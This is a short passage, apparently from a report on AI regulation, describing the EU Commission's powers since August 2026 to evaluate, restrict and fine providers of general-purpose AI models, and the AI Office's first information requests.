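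That search took place before the EU could enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even if companies fully complied, the public would not see the filtering criteria unless companies chose to publish them.
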